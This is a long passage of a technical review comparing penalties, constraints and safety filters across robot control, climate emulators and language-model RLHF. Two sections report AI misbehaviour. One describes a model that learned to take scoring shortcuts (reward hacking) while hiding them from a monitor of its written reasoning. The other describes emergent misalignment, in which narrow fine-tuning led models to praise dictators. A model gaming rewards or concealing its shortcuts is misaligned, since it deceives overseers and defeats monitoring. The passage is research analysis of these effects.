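*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a filter with a Lagrangian method. The agents balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a simulated quadrotor, and choose each command and how long to hold it. Longer holds earn more reward because they save communication. At each decision, a simple model predicts the next tilt. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the filter substitutes a safe command from a standard controller and holds it for the shortest allowed time. The Lagrangian agents have the same prediction but no filter. They receive a penalty whenever the prediction exceeds the threshold, with a multiplier that rises if this happens in more than 1% of steps.

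The table gives the share of steps in which the actual tilt exceeded the threshold, for the best checkpoint of each run, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Violations, override | Violations, Lagrangian | Steps on which the override acted | Average hold, override | Average hold, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0% | 7.95% | 0.37% | 0.385 s | 0.304 s |
| Cart and pole | 0% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.308 s | 0.149 s |
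| Quadrotor | 0% | 35.40% | 1.96% | 0.281 s | 0.188 s |

(Haroon and colleagues describe the override's zeros as true by construction. An appendix concedes that their proof alone doesn't guarantee that the tilt stays below the threshold.)

The 35.4% is weak evidence of how the two formulations would compare at a shared optimum, because the Lagrangian agents never got near their 1% budget on the quadrotor. Blocked actions alone cannot explain the gap either, since the override acted on only about 2% of steps. The override agents also received a fixed penalty of 100 each time it acted, so training strongly discouraged their networks from approaching the threshold. Each intervention also steered the system back to states that were easier to control. Running these agents with the override off would show how much of their safety the networks had learned. Haroon and colleagues report agents without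 an override, which held commands for less time, but these appear to be separate agents trained without it.

For a more complex quadrotor, Haroon and colleagues switched to SAC, an algorithm with a built-in entropy bonus. The override agent and the Lagrangian agent then both had no violations, with average holds of 0.302 and about 0.31 seconds. The override never acted, even when they changed the quadrotor's mass by 30% or disturbed its thrust, so the same frozen network would have flown the same way without it in all these tests. The network's safety there came from what it had learned, though it may have learned some of that from training with the override.

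The cart and pole gave a different result. With the usual mass, the override acted on 0.04% of steps. With the mass cut by 30%, it acted on 13.9%, and every episode still ended safely. The override was providing safety that the network had not learned for the lighter cart. It is harder to say how badly the network would have done without the override, because after the first action that the override would have replaced, the cart would have reached states that never came up in the test.

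## Image classifiers and climate emulators tested on unseen domains

The override kept the lighter cart upright because it checked every action, including actions taken in states that never came up in training. In supervised learning, a designer who wants a network's predictions to obey a rule can similarly either enforce it on the training data, with a penalty or a constraint, or build it into the network so that no prediction can break it. Researchers have tried all three methods on image classifiers or climate models, then tested the frozen networks on data from new domains, such as another hospital or a warmer climate.

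### The same digit in a different color

In *domain generalization*, a model is trained on data from several domains and then tested on one it has never seen. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, wanted a classifier whose output stays the same when only the domain changes. For instance, an image of cells should get the same diagnosis whichever hospital stained the slide. If G(x, e) is image x as it would look in domain e, the ideal constraint on a classifier f is f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every image and every domain. When domains differ only in appearance and the constraint holds exactly, the classifier has the same error in every domain.

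Nobody has a formula for G in real hospitals, so Robey and colleagues trained a second network to restyle images from the training domains. They also replaced exact equality with a limit on D, the average KL divergence between the classifier's output for an image and its output for a restyled copy. They trained with the Lagrangian method to keep D at or below a small margin. This enforces the rule on restyled training images, so at a new hospital the rule holds only as far as the learned restyling resembles the real change.

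On Camelyon17, a set of about 400,000 images of possibly cancerous cells, the method reached 94.8% accuracy at an unseen hospital, compared with 73.3% for ordinary training. Gains elsewhere were much smaller. Accuracy rose from 51.3% to 52.3% on aerial scenes (FMoW), from 83.0% to 85.6% on a mix of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS), and from 77.2% to 77.9% on VLCS, another image benchmark, where a rival method reached 78.7%. These results give no evidence about penalties, because Robey and colleagues trained a fixed-λ version only on ColoredMNIST.

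ColoredMNIST consists of handwritten digits in two colors. The color agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. A classifier that ignores color can get at most 75% right, so color is the better clue in the first two domains. An ordinary classifier trained on those two scored 10% on the third. The table gives accuracy on whichever domain was left out of training. "Extra images" means that the ordinary loss also included restyled copies.

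| Training method | First domain left out | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 50.1% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| Learned multiplier | 73.7% | 68.4% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Fixed penalty, extra images | 73.3% | 73.7% | 27.2% | 58.1% |
| Learned multiplier, extra images | 72.7% | 71.4% | 33.2% | 59.0% |

Robey and colleagues compare the second and third rows and attribute the ten-point gap to the learned multiplier. But the two versions were not matched in training. The fixed penalty left D well above the margin of 0.025 required of the other version, so the penalized classifier was already less invariant before it was tested on the new domain. It also trained on extra images. When both versions use extra images, as in the last two rows, the average gap shrinks to 0.9 points. For a fair test, the fixed weight should have been raised until D fell to the margin, and the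 classifiers then compared on the left-out domain.

The multiplier's path also differed between domains. With the first or second domain left out, the classifier met the margin early and λ fell to zero. With the third left out, λ had to rise before the classifier complied, and this is where the learned multiplier had its whole advantage. In the second domain the fixed penalty did better by five points. (ColoredMNIST also breaks the theory's assumption that domains differ only in appearance, since the color there depends on the label.)

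### Conservation laws in a warmer climate

Climate models are too coarse to resolve individual clouds, so some researchers train a network to predict what the clouds in each column of air will do. *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* (Beucler, Rasp and colleagues, 2019) trains such an emulator on a simulated ocean-covered planet. The emulator reads 304 numbers describing the column and outputs 218, which should satisfy four conservation laws, for energy, water, sunlight and the heat radiation emitted by the planet. A network trained only for accuracy violates all four slightly, and over decades of simulated time, small errors can create or destroy enough energy to outweigh the effect of greenhouse gases.

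They tried two remedies. One adds a penalty to the loss, which becomes αP + (1 − α) × error, where P is the mean squared violation of the laws. The other changes the architecture so that the network outputs only 214 numbers and four fixed layers calculate the rest from the laws. For example, the sunlight absorbed at the surface is what enters at the top of the column minus what the air absorbs on the way down.

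In principle, the penalty and the exact constraint have the same training optimum. Squared error is lowest when the network predicts the average outcome for each input. Every outcome in the simulation obeys the laws, and because the laws are linear, the average does too. The most accurate predictor therefore has a penalty of zero, and it is optimal both under the exact constraint and with the penalty at any α below 1. Any difference between trained networks comes from limited capacity, imperfect training and inputs that the training data did not cover.

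Beucler and colleagues then froze the networks and ran them on a planet whose surface was 4 °C warmer. Both measures are mean squares, in W²/m⁴.

| Network | Error, training climate | Error, warmer climate | Violation, training climate | Violation, warmer climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 156 | 633 | 458 | 300,000 |
| Penalty, α = 0.01 | 154 | 471 | 125 | 2,000 |
| Penalty, α = 0.5 | 177 | 496 | 5.0 | 470 |
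| Architecture | 169 | 567 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The architecture satisfied the laws to within rounding error in both climates, while violations grew 16-fold under the light penalty and 94-fold under the heavy one between the training climate and the warmer one. Yet both penalized networks predicted the warmer climate more accurately than the architecture did. The size of their advantage is uncertain because the reported spreads are across samples of air, not training runs, and the networks' errors already differed in the training climate.

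*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) is a follow-up that used a year of simulation for training instead of three months. Errors in the training climate were much closer to each other this time, at 149 with no rule, 151 with a light penalty and 152 with the laws built into the architecture. The researchers also tried training a network without the fixed layers and using the laws to calculate the four missing outputs afterwards. Overall error stayed within 3%, but the calculated outputs were usually worse. In one case the squared error was 240, compared with 44 with the layers in place during training.

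*Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2020) then tested networks of these three kinds on the tropics of the warmer planet, where temperatures lay outside the training data. All of them failed, with errors as large as a fivefold overestimate of how much the clouds moisten the air. The same group's 2019 climate-change test had suggested that physical constraints help a network generalize, but by 2020 the group called them insufficient. Changing the inputs did help. Air can hold roughly 7% more water vapor per degree of warming, so the amounts of vapor in the warmer tropics were new to the networks. Relative humidity, the share of the maximum that the air actually holds, changes much less. Using it as the input, and rescaling the outputs in a similar way, greatly reduced the errors, though clouds that formed higher up in the warmer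 air still caused some.

These emulators are now outdated, but the problem remains. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) adds an exact energy constraint to a newer emulator, partly because an earlier one had clearly failed to conserve energy when carbon dioxide abruptly quadrupled. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) argues that machine-learned emulators still aren't robust outside the climate they were trained on.

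### Why a built-in rule holds on every input

Suppose a network must split a quantity x into two parts, y₁ and y₂, that add up to x. In the training data x runs from 0 to 1 and the right split is always half and half. A penalized network learns both parts separately. It gets both exactly right up to x = 1, but beyond that, where it has no data, each output stays at 0.5. A second network has the rule built in. It learns only y₁, in the same way, and calculates y₂ as x − y₁. At x = 3 they give:

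| | y₁ | y₂ | Sum | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Rule trained with a penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Rule built in | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |

The built-in rule holds whatever the learned weights are, because (x − y₁) + y₁ = x for any y₁. The penalized network already satisfied the rule on every training example, so neither a larger penalty coefficient nor a constraint would have helped, as with the harm that never came up in CoinRun. But the network with the built-in rule is just as inaccurate as the penalized one, and satisfies the rule only because its errors cancel in the sum.

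Some invariances can be built into a model in the same way. To make a classifier ignore quarter turns, a designer can run it on all four rotations of an image and average the outputs. A quarter turn only reorders the four outputs, so the average stays the same for any weights and any image. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) compared this with training on rotated copies. The outputs of the networks trained that way varied little across rotations of images like those in training, but on other images their invariance could fail, and it differed much more from seed to seed. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that learned invariance carried over mildly to new datasets, but recommended built-in invariance as the safer choice where invariance is critical.

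This works only if someone can write the rule down. Conservation of energy is an equation and a quarter turn is a known operation, but the difference between two hospitals' slides is neither, so Robey and colleagues had to learn a model of it, G, and train for invariance.

Training usually enforces a rule on average, and an average can hide bad cases even without a distribution shift. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) looked at violations on individual test samples after fine-tuning language models. Raising a fixed penalty lowered the average violation but left the worst cases largely unchanged, and tightening a limit on the average also left a long tail of violations.

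### Hard and soft rules in 2026

Engineers call a rule *soft* if a penalty encourages it and *hard* if it is enforced exactly. The best-known use of soft rules is in physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve the equations of a physical system. The case against soft rules in these networks is mostly the argument above, and direct comparisons under distribution shift are scarce. *Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network* (2026) compared two ways of teaching a network that air doesn't move at the surface of a wing. Trained multipliers cut the spurious speed there by up to a factor of 100 relative to a soft penalty. This result shows how well training enforced the rule, not how well the rule holds under new conditions.

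*The Matching Principle* (2026) trained a classifier to ignore the directions in which background clutter changes the data, then tested it on altered pictures of clothing. A hard projection, which removes those directions entirely, gave 76.2% accuracy under shift, against 67.7% for a projection that spread its effect evenly over all directions. With a soft penalty at its usual weight of 2, targeting the right directions made almost no difference. Targeting them began to beat spreading the penalty evenly only at weights of about 32, and at 128, penalizing the wrong directions worked about as well as penalizing the right ones. The penalty did not reproduce the hard projection's result at any weight tried, but the experiment did not first match the two in training.

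Hard rules can also fail, by hiding a network's errors from the training score. *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators* (Chapman, Schreck and Sha, 2026) describes fine-tuning a climate emulator whose rainfall passes through a corrector. The corrector multiplies rain everywhere by one factor so that the planet's water budget balances, and training scored only the corrected rain. If the network halves its rainfall, the factor doubles and the score stays the same, much as the speed filter turned proposals of 5, 12 and 50 into the same speed. Over 18 passes through the data, the network's own rainfall went from 4% too low to 20% too low, while the corrected total stayed within 2% of the target and the budget balanced perfectly.

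To find the cause of the runaway, Chapman and colleagues tested all four combinations of two choices, whether to score the corrected or the uncorrected rain and whether to add a soft penalty on the size of the correction. Only the version that scored corrected rain without a penalty ran away, needing corrections of 60% to 70%. In the other three, the average correction was about 1% or less. Each version was run only once, but the runaway had also occurred in two longer runs. Here, the soft penalty kept the needed corrections small, while the corrector guaranteed that the final output met the constraint.

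Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the best-designed recent experiment, reported in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*. They further trained ACE2, an existing emulator with a similar corrector that enforces a hard rule, either with or without correction. They then ran each resulting network both ways, using up to nine seeds. They also tried sham corrections, such as the real one shifted to the wrong longitude, to check that any benefit came from the physics.

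Correction greatly improved how well the emulator followed the rules but had little effect on its accuracy. In a three-seed test, the emulator predicted negative rainfall 33.1% of the time without correction and never with it, and the drift in the mass of dry air, measured as pressure, fell from 1,332 pascals to 0.06. Across nine seeds, correction reduced the error in one-day forecasts by 1.0% for temperature and 2.6% for rainfall, but the rainfall improvement was gone by day three. Over 10 and 30 days, rainfall error was about 2% higher with correction.

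Zhang and colleagues then turned correction off for networks that had trained with it. These networks' rainfall error was 59.7% higher than that of networks trained without correction after one day, and 7.1% higher after three days. The difference then reversed in all three seeds, and the networks trained with correction had 13.5% less rainfall error at 10 days and 15.7% less at 30 days. Their temperature error at 10 days was still 11.5% higher. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the initial gap in rainfall error would keep growing.

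With correction off, the network receives its own uncorrected forecasts as inputs, so this tests a frozen policy under one kind of shift. The test months come from a period that ACE2 had seen in its original training, so the climate isn't new, and no version learned the conservation laws from a penalty. The experiment does show that a hard rule can change what a network learns, and that a small extra loss term can alter the effect. When Zhang and colleagues also scored the uncorrected rainfall in the loss, with a weight of only 0.005, the three-day deficit of 4.9% on their test months became an advantage of 4.4% in all nine seeds, and one-day forecasts with the corrector on also improved slightly.

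## Training language models with several reward models: fixed weights or limits

Training a language model can itself cause a shift, whereas in the tests so far the shift came from outside the training run, as with a new patient, a lighter cart or a warmer planet. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. If it scores two answers r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

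The reward model has only learned from the kinds of answers that people compared. Suppose those answers were 50 to 200 words long, and the longer one was usually better. A reward model that adds a point for every 50 words fits these comparisons well, but they include no 2,000-word answers to test it. Training therefore pushes the language model toward longer and longer answers, beyond the range where the reward model is reliable. The score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called *reward-model overoptimization*.

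If a reward model scores longer answers higher, a fixed weight on it keeps rewarding extra length, however long the answers already are. A limit could stop training from raising the score past the point where it becomes misleading, if someone can find that point.

### Finding the point where a reward model misleads

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for overoptimization with two rewards at once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real one. The other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged quality by averaging six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the real line and three of how varied the text was. They chose these measures to make overoptimization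 visible, not to model human preferences.

They first trained models on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty. Quality rose with the reward and then fell, and they call the turning point a *proxy point*. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best value of one can depend on the other. They therefore fitted a surface to the data from all these runs, with quality as a function of both rewards, and took its peak, at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, as the joint proxy point. (None of the runs had reached this peak, so it was a prediction.)

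They then compared five training objectives. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and KL here measures how far the model has moved from the original GPT-2.

| Method | Objective | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximize a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, with a limit on KL | Below the best two |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize a fixed weighted sum of squared distances from the proxy points | Below the best two |
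| All-PPO | Maximize a fixed weighted sum, with neither reward above its proxy point | Below the best two |
| μ-PPO | Minimize KL, with both rewards at or above their proxy points | Second |
| ξ-PPO | Minimize KL, with both rewards exactly at their proxy points | Best, by a small margin |

Moskovitz and colleagues plot the quality scores but don't tabulate them; during the main runs, the scores lie between roughly 0.58 and 0.70. The last three methods learn their multipliers. In ξ-PPO a multiplier can also become negative, which pushes a reward above its proxy point back down. Multipliers can't fall below zero in μ-PPO, and the intent score drifted past its proxy point, which may be why μ-PPO finished slightly lower. All-PPO swung back and forth during training, as the walking figure in *ReLOAD* did.

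The limits had to be accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10% too low, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but leveled off at lower quality. Limits 10% too high also gave worse results, because training pushed the rewards beyond the point where they were useful.

One of their tests resembles a test of continued training with the objective unchanged. They tuned PPO and ξ-PPO for runs of 128,000 steps, then trained each for three times as long, with three seeds. The quality of ξ-PPO was more stable, as one would expect if the fixed weights were right only for a particular length of training while the proxy points stayed right for longer.

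But the experiment doesn't isolate the difference between a penalty and a constraint. The PPO baseline already had a limit on KL, with a coefficient that rose and fell like a multiplier. ξ-PPO removed that limit, made KL the objective and put limits on the rewards instead. Both methods had a tuning budget of ten runs, so the experiment is a fair comparison of the two methods as a whole. However, it didn't match them at a shared optimum, and all the conversations came from one dataset.

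A matched version should be possible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, study the problem of maximizing a reward minus a KL penalty while keeping other scores above set levels. If the policy can be any probability distribution over answers, the problem is convex and has a unique solution at λ*. For ξ-PPO, the corresponding solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

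(probability under the original model) × exp(μ₁ × METEOR + μ₂ × intent),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the final multipliers, measured relative to the weight on KL. A designer who used the same two numbers as fixed weights from the start would get the same formula, and therefore the same optimum.

Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that ξ-PPO did better because it learned the weights alongside the policy, and they cite the scalarization fallacy as a reason fixed optimal multipliers can fail. In the idealized version of their problem, though, the KL term rules out the ties behind that fallacy. That holds only approximately for a real network, and Zhang and colleagues warn that methods which update the policy and the multiplier together often fail to converge. So ξ-PPO may have done better because it took a better path through training, or because ten runs weren't enough to find the right fixed weights.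 Training PPO with ξ-PPO's final multipliers would help separate these explanations.

### The case for a fixed penalty on excess harm

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for the opposite change, from a learned multiplier to a fixed coefficient. Their target is Safe RLHF, an earlier method that trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harm. It maximizes helpfulness while a Lagrangian method keeps average cost below a limit d. Pandit and colleagues object that the multiplier makes training unstable, and that standard guarantees cover only the average over many training steps and not the final model. They instead maximize

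R − λ × max(0, C − d)

with a constant λ. This is the exact penalty from the two-action case.

Their theorem says that if rewards never exceed R_max in size and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under this objective earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum and exceeds the limit by at most ε. The constrained optimum incurs no penalty, so its score equals its reward. The penalized optimum scores at least as high, and its reward is at least its score because a penalty can only lower a score. If its cost exceeded the limit by more than ε, the penalty would be larger than R_max and its score would be negative, which is lower than the constrained optimum's score as long as that optimum's reward isn't negative. If rewards can range from −R_max to R_max, λ has to be twice as large.

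For rewards between 0 and 10 and an allowed overshoot of 0.05, the theorem requires a λ of 200. Pandit and colleagues try several values of λ instead of using R_max to choose one. At λ = 30, all the answers they plotted were within the limit, but helpfulness fell sharply. With the same range of rewards, that λ would guarantee only that average cost exceeds the limit by no more than 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1.

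The loss of helpfulness is surprising, because raising an exact penalty beyond the constraint's multiplier shouldn't change the optimum. Noise may explain it, since training estimates the average cost from a batch of answers and the penalty acts only on batches whose estimate exceeds the limit. If the multiplier at the optimum is 3 and λ is 30, the penalty balances the reward when about one batch in ten is over the limit, so the average cost settles below the limit. A larger λ therefore leaves more of the allowed cost unused.

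Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model. Safe RLHF's cost model learned partly from comparisons, which require it to rank one safe answer as more harmful than another, and this can lead it to classify a safe answer as unsafe. When Pandit and colleagues trained both kinds of cost model on the same data, Safe RLHF's kind labeled 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, and theirs labeled 22.

They then tested the finished systems on 500 ordinary prompts. Both gave many answers that were safe and helpful, and the new system gave more. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, the new system gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, this evaluation used the new system's own cost model, which its policy had trained against. Human judges saw a smaller difference. Across 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, they found the new system's answer less harmful in 677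 cases and Safe RLHF's less harmful in 455. They found the new system's answer more helpful in 602 cases and Safe RLHF's more helpful in 503.

These comparisons didn't control for helpfulness or training data. The new cost model was trained on about 2,500 selected examples, many of them jailbreaks, while the baseline's was trained on the original Safe RLHF data. A follow-up test separates the effect of the cost model from that of the objective. The table shows human judgments.

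| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty on excess | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Learned multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty on excess | 93.6% | 90.3% |

With the new cost model, switching to the fixed penalty raised the share of safe answers by 18 points. But if both objectives use the same cost model, the same limit and a KL term, and λ is large enough, they should have the same optimum. A gap this wide suggests that at least one of the runs ended far from that optimum, or that the limits differed in effect. The result is evidence about which method trains better in practice. It provides little evidence about how a penalty and a constraint differ when both are trained well, since both objectives contain the limit and none of the four versions penalized all harm at a fixed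 rate.

### How normalization changes the price

A designer who has worked out the right coefficient may still end up training with a different one. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) examines GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models. GRPO generates a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the answer's *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

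The obvious way to combine a reward R and a cost C is to compute S = R − λC for each answer and then normalize S. Girgis and colleagues show that this is equivalent to normalizing R and C separately and then weighting them by σ_R/σ_S and λσ_C/σ_S, where each σ is a standard deviation within the group of answers. The weights therefore depend on how much the rewards and costs vary within the group.

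Suppose four answers have rewards of 0, 4, 0 and 4 and costs of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Then σ_R is 2 and σ_C is 0.5. With λ = 2, the combined scores are 0, 4, −2 and 2, and their standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. The next table gives the weights on the normalized reward and cost for λ = 2 and λ = 8.

| What GRPO normalizes | λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The combined score | 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
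| The combined score | 8 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Reward and cost separately | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward and cost separately | 8 | 1 | 8 |

When GRPO normalizes the combined score, quadrupling λ only doubles the weight on cost, and it halves the weight on reward. On a second prompt, suppose the four answers are equally helpful and differ only in cost. The combined scores are then 0, 0, −λ and −λ. The advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1 for any positive λ, so a coefficient of 0.01 discourages the harmful answers as strongly as a coefficient of 100.

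This probably explains one of Girgis and colleagues' results. They trained an agent to cross a grid to a goal without stepping on lava. With the combined score and fixed weights, even a weight of 0.01 on lava almost eliminated lava contact. The agent earned reward only at the goal, so many early groups must have contained no successes, and lava contact was the only part of the score that varied within them. When they instead used learned multipliers and allowed violations at a rate of 1%, the combined version still kept violations near zero. The version with separate normalization used the allowance and trained more consistently across five seeds.

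Girgis and colleagues recommend separate normalization, but they acknowledge that it doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian exactly. In the first group above, dividing the reward by 2 and the cost by 0.5 turns a stated price of 2 into an actual price of 8. If harm became so rare that only one answer in a group of 100 had a cost of 1, σ_C would fall to about 0.1, and the actual price would be about 40. (Normalizing the combined score has the opposite merit. It keeps the stated price within each group, but gives some groups much more influence than others.)

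This matters more for a fixed penalty than for a constraint. If the penalty is four times too high, a Lagrangian method can compensate by lowering its multiplier. Nothing corrects the error when a designer calculates λ* and sets it as a fixed coefficient. Two runs that should share an optimum in theory could then end with different policies because of one line of code.

### Frozen driving policies in disturbed scenes

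Girgis and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path from camera images. They tested it, without further training, on scenes from ordinary driving and on synthetic scenes in which the car had to recover from a disturbed starting position. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 in any scene where the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or breaks certain other rules.

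| Training | Score, ordinary | Score, disturbed | Stayed in drivable area, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| Fixed weights, separate normalization | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| Limits, combined normalization | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Limits, separate normalization | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| Limits, PPO with learned multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

(The fixed weights in the second row are the better of two sets, chosen after looking at the imitation model's weaknesses. The limits allowed each kind of violation in 1% of cases, which none of the constrained models achieved for the drivable area.)

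This is a rare test of fixed weights and limits under a real shift, with the policies frozen. With separate normalization, the constrained policy was ahead by 0.151 in ordinary scenes and by 0.131 in disturbed ones. Limits gave a better policy, but the advantage existed before the shift and didn't grow. The fixed weights had not been tuned to make the two policies leave the drivable area equally often in ordinary scenes, so the test doesn't show how policies matched in this way would compare under the shift.

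The last row is a warning. The PPO version and the constrained version with combined normalization trained under the same limits and scored almost the same in ordinary scenes, 0.737 and 0.743, but their scores differed by 0.100 in disturbed scenes. The PPO version was already driving more cautiously and covering less ground before the shift. Still, changing how training enforced a constraint made nearly as much difference after the shift as replacing fixed weights with limits. The results table gives no spread between seeds for either comparison.

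The same thing happened on grade-school math problems, where Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and set limits on errors. With their 7-billion-parameter model, the constrained version got 73.1% right with combined normalization and 88.7% with separate normalization. A baseline without learned limits fell between them at 76.8%. Its answers were half as long as those of the constrained version with separate normalization, so those two weren't matched either.

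### When training acts on the model's written reasoning

Limits and penalties both rely on a measurement of harm, and training can change what the measurement detects. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms associated with shortcuts (ways to score well without properly doing the task) became 61% less frequent, but features of solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

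In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. It doesn't show that the pressure caused the rise in shortcuts, since the quoted passage gives no figure for how often the model took shortcuts in the comparison run.

Whether the designer penalizes or constrains how often the model mentions shortcuts, the model could learn to hide them while still taking them. Suppose the constraint allows mentions in at most 2% of answers. While mentions were above 2%, a Lagrangian method would keep raising its multiplier, which would add to the pressure to hide shortcuts. A model that took a shortcut every time but mentioned it in only 1% of answers would meet the limit. The method would then lower the multiplier toward zero, just as it would for a model that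 had stopped taking shortcuts.

A fixed penalty discourages every mention, including the last few, whereas a limit stops discouraging mentions once they are rare enough. A loose limit might therefore leave more open mentions for a monitor to find. The results that Cheng quotes don't show whether this happens, because they don't compare a fixed penalty with a limit.

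## Narrow fine-tuning held in place by a KL penalty, then released

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one domain can make it behave badly in others, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

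A designer who wants only the narrow behavior weighs how well the model fits the new data against how much its behavior changes everywhere else. One research team limited those changes with a fixed KL penalty, then removed the penalty and kept training.

### Bad advice in medicine only

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, tried to teach a model to give bad medical advice without changing its other behavior. After plain fine-tuning on 6,000 bad medical answers, the model gave bad advice on medical questions about 60% of the time, but it also gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time.

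Adding good advice from other domains didn't separate bad medical advice from general misalignment either. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. General misalignment reached zero with one bad example for every 12 good ones, but at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty did work. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write parallel examples in other domains such as finance, each with a good and a bad answer. They then minimized

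loss on the bad medical answers + λ × KL divergence from the original model on the other domains.

With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. This worked with three kinds of add-on to one layer of the model: a steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 LoRA adapter. The steering vector, the simplest of the three, is a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small trainable matrices to the layer's frozen weights, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

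### Why the narrow solution didn't last

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways.

They scaled each add-on by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data. The narrow add-ons typically had to be larger to reach their lowest loss, and even then the general add-ons fit the data better.

To test how noise affects the loss, they replaced an add-on x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, this rotates x without changing its length, and ε = 0.1 gives a rotation of about 6 degrees. The narrow solution's loss rose more at every noise level.

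When training on the medical data continued from the narrow solution with the KL penalty removed, both the steering vector and the LoRA adapters reverted to general misalignment.

A model with two weights shows how these results fit together. The weight n affects only medical answers, while g affects answers in every domain. The medical output is n + 2g and its target is 1, so g can reach the target with a smaller weight than n can. The training objective is half the squared error plus a small L2 penalty, 0.05(n² + g²). While the model is held in place, the objective also includes a penalty of (λ/2)g² on changes to non-medical answers, with λ = 40.

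| | n | g | Squared error | n² + g² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on | 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.0081 | 0.81 |
| Trained further without it | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.0004 | 0.19 |

At the moment of release, the slope of the remaining objective with respect to g is about −0.18, so training increases g until the general solution takes over. That solution has both a lower error and smaller weights. If we also drop the L2 penalty from the start, n = 1 and g = 0 fit the data perfectly, and removing λ changes nothing. Release moves a model only if the remaining objective still pushes it somewhere. In the real models, the medical data were apparently still pushing toward the general solution, and the KL penalty was balancing that push. (Removing an action mask changes a policy's behavior at once, whereas removing a KL penalty changes nothing until training resumes.)

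It's less clear why the general solution fits the medical data better in a real model. One guess is that a narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that this test occasionally fails. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the training answer, so even rare failures can add a lot to the loss. Suppose a general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model gives 0.55 on 95% of questions and 0.001 on the 5% where its test fails. Its average probability is slightly higher, but its average loss is 0.91. However, language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so this guess must also explain why the test would fail.

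### A weak penalty that hid the problem

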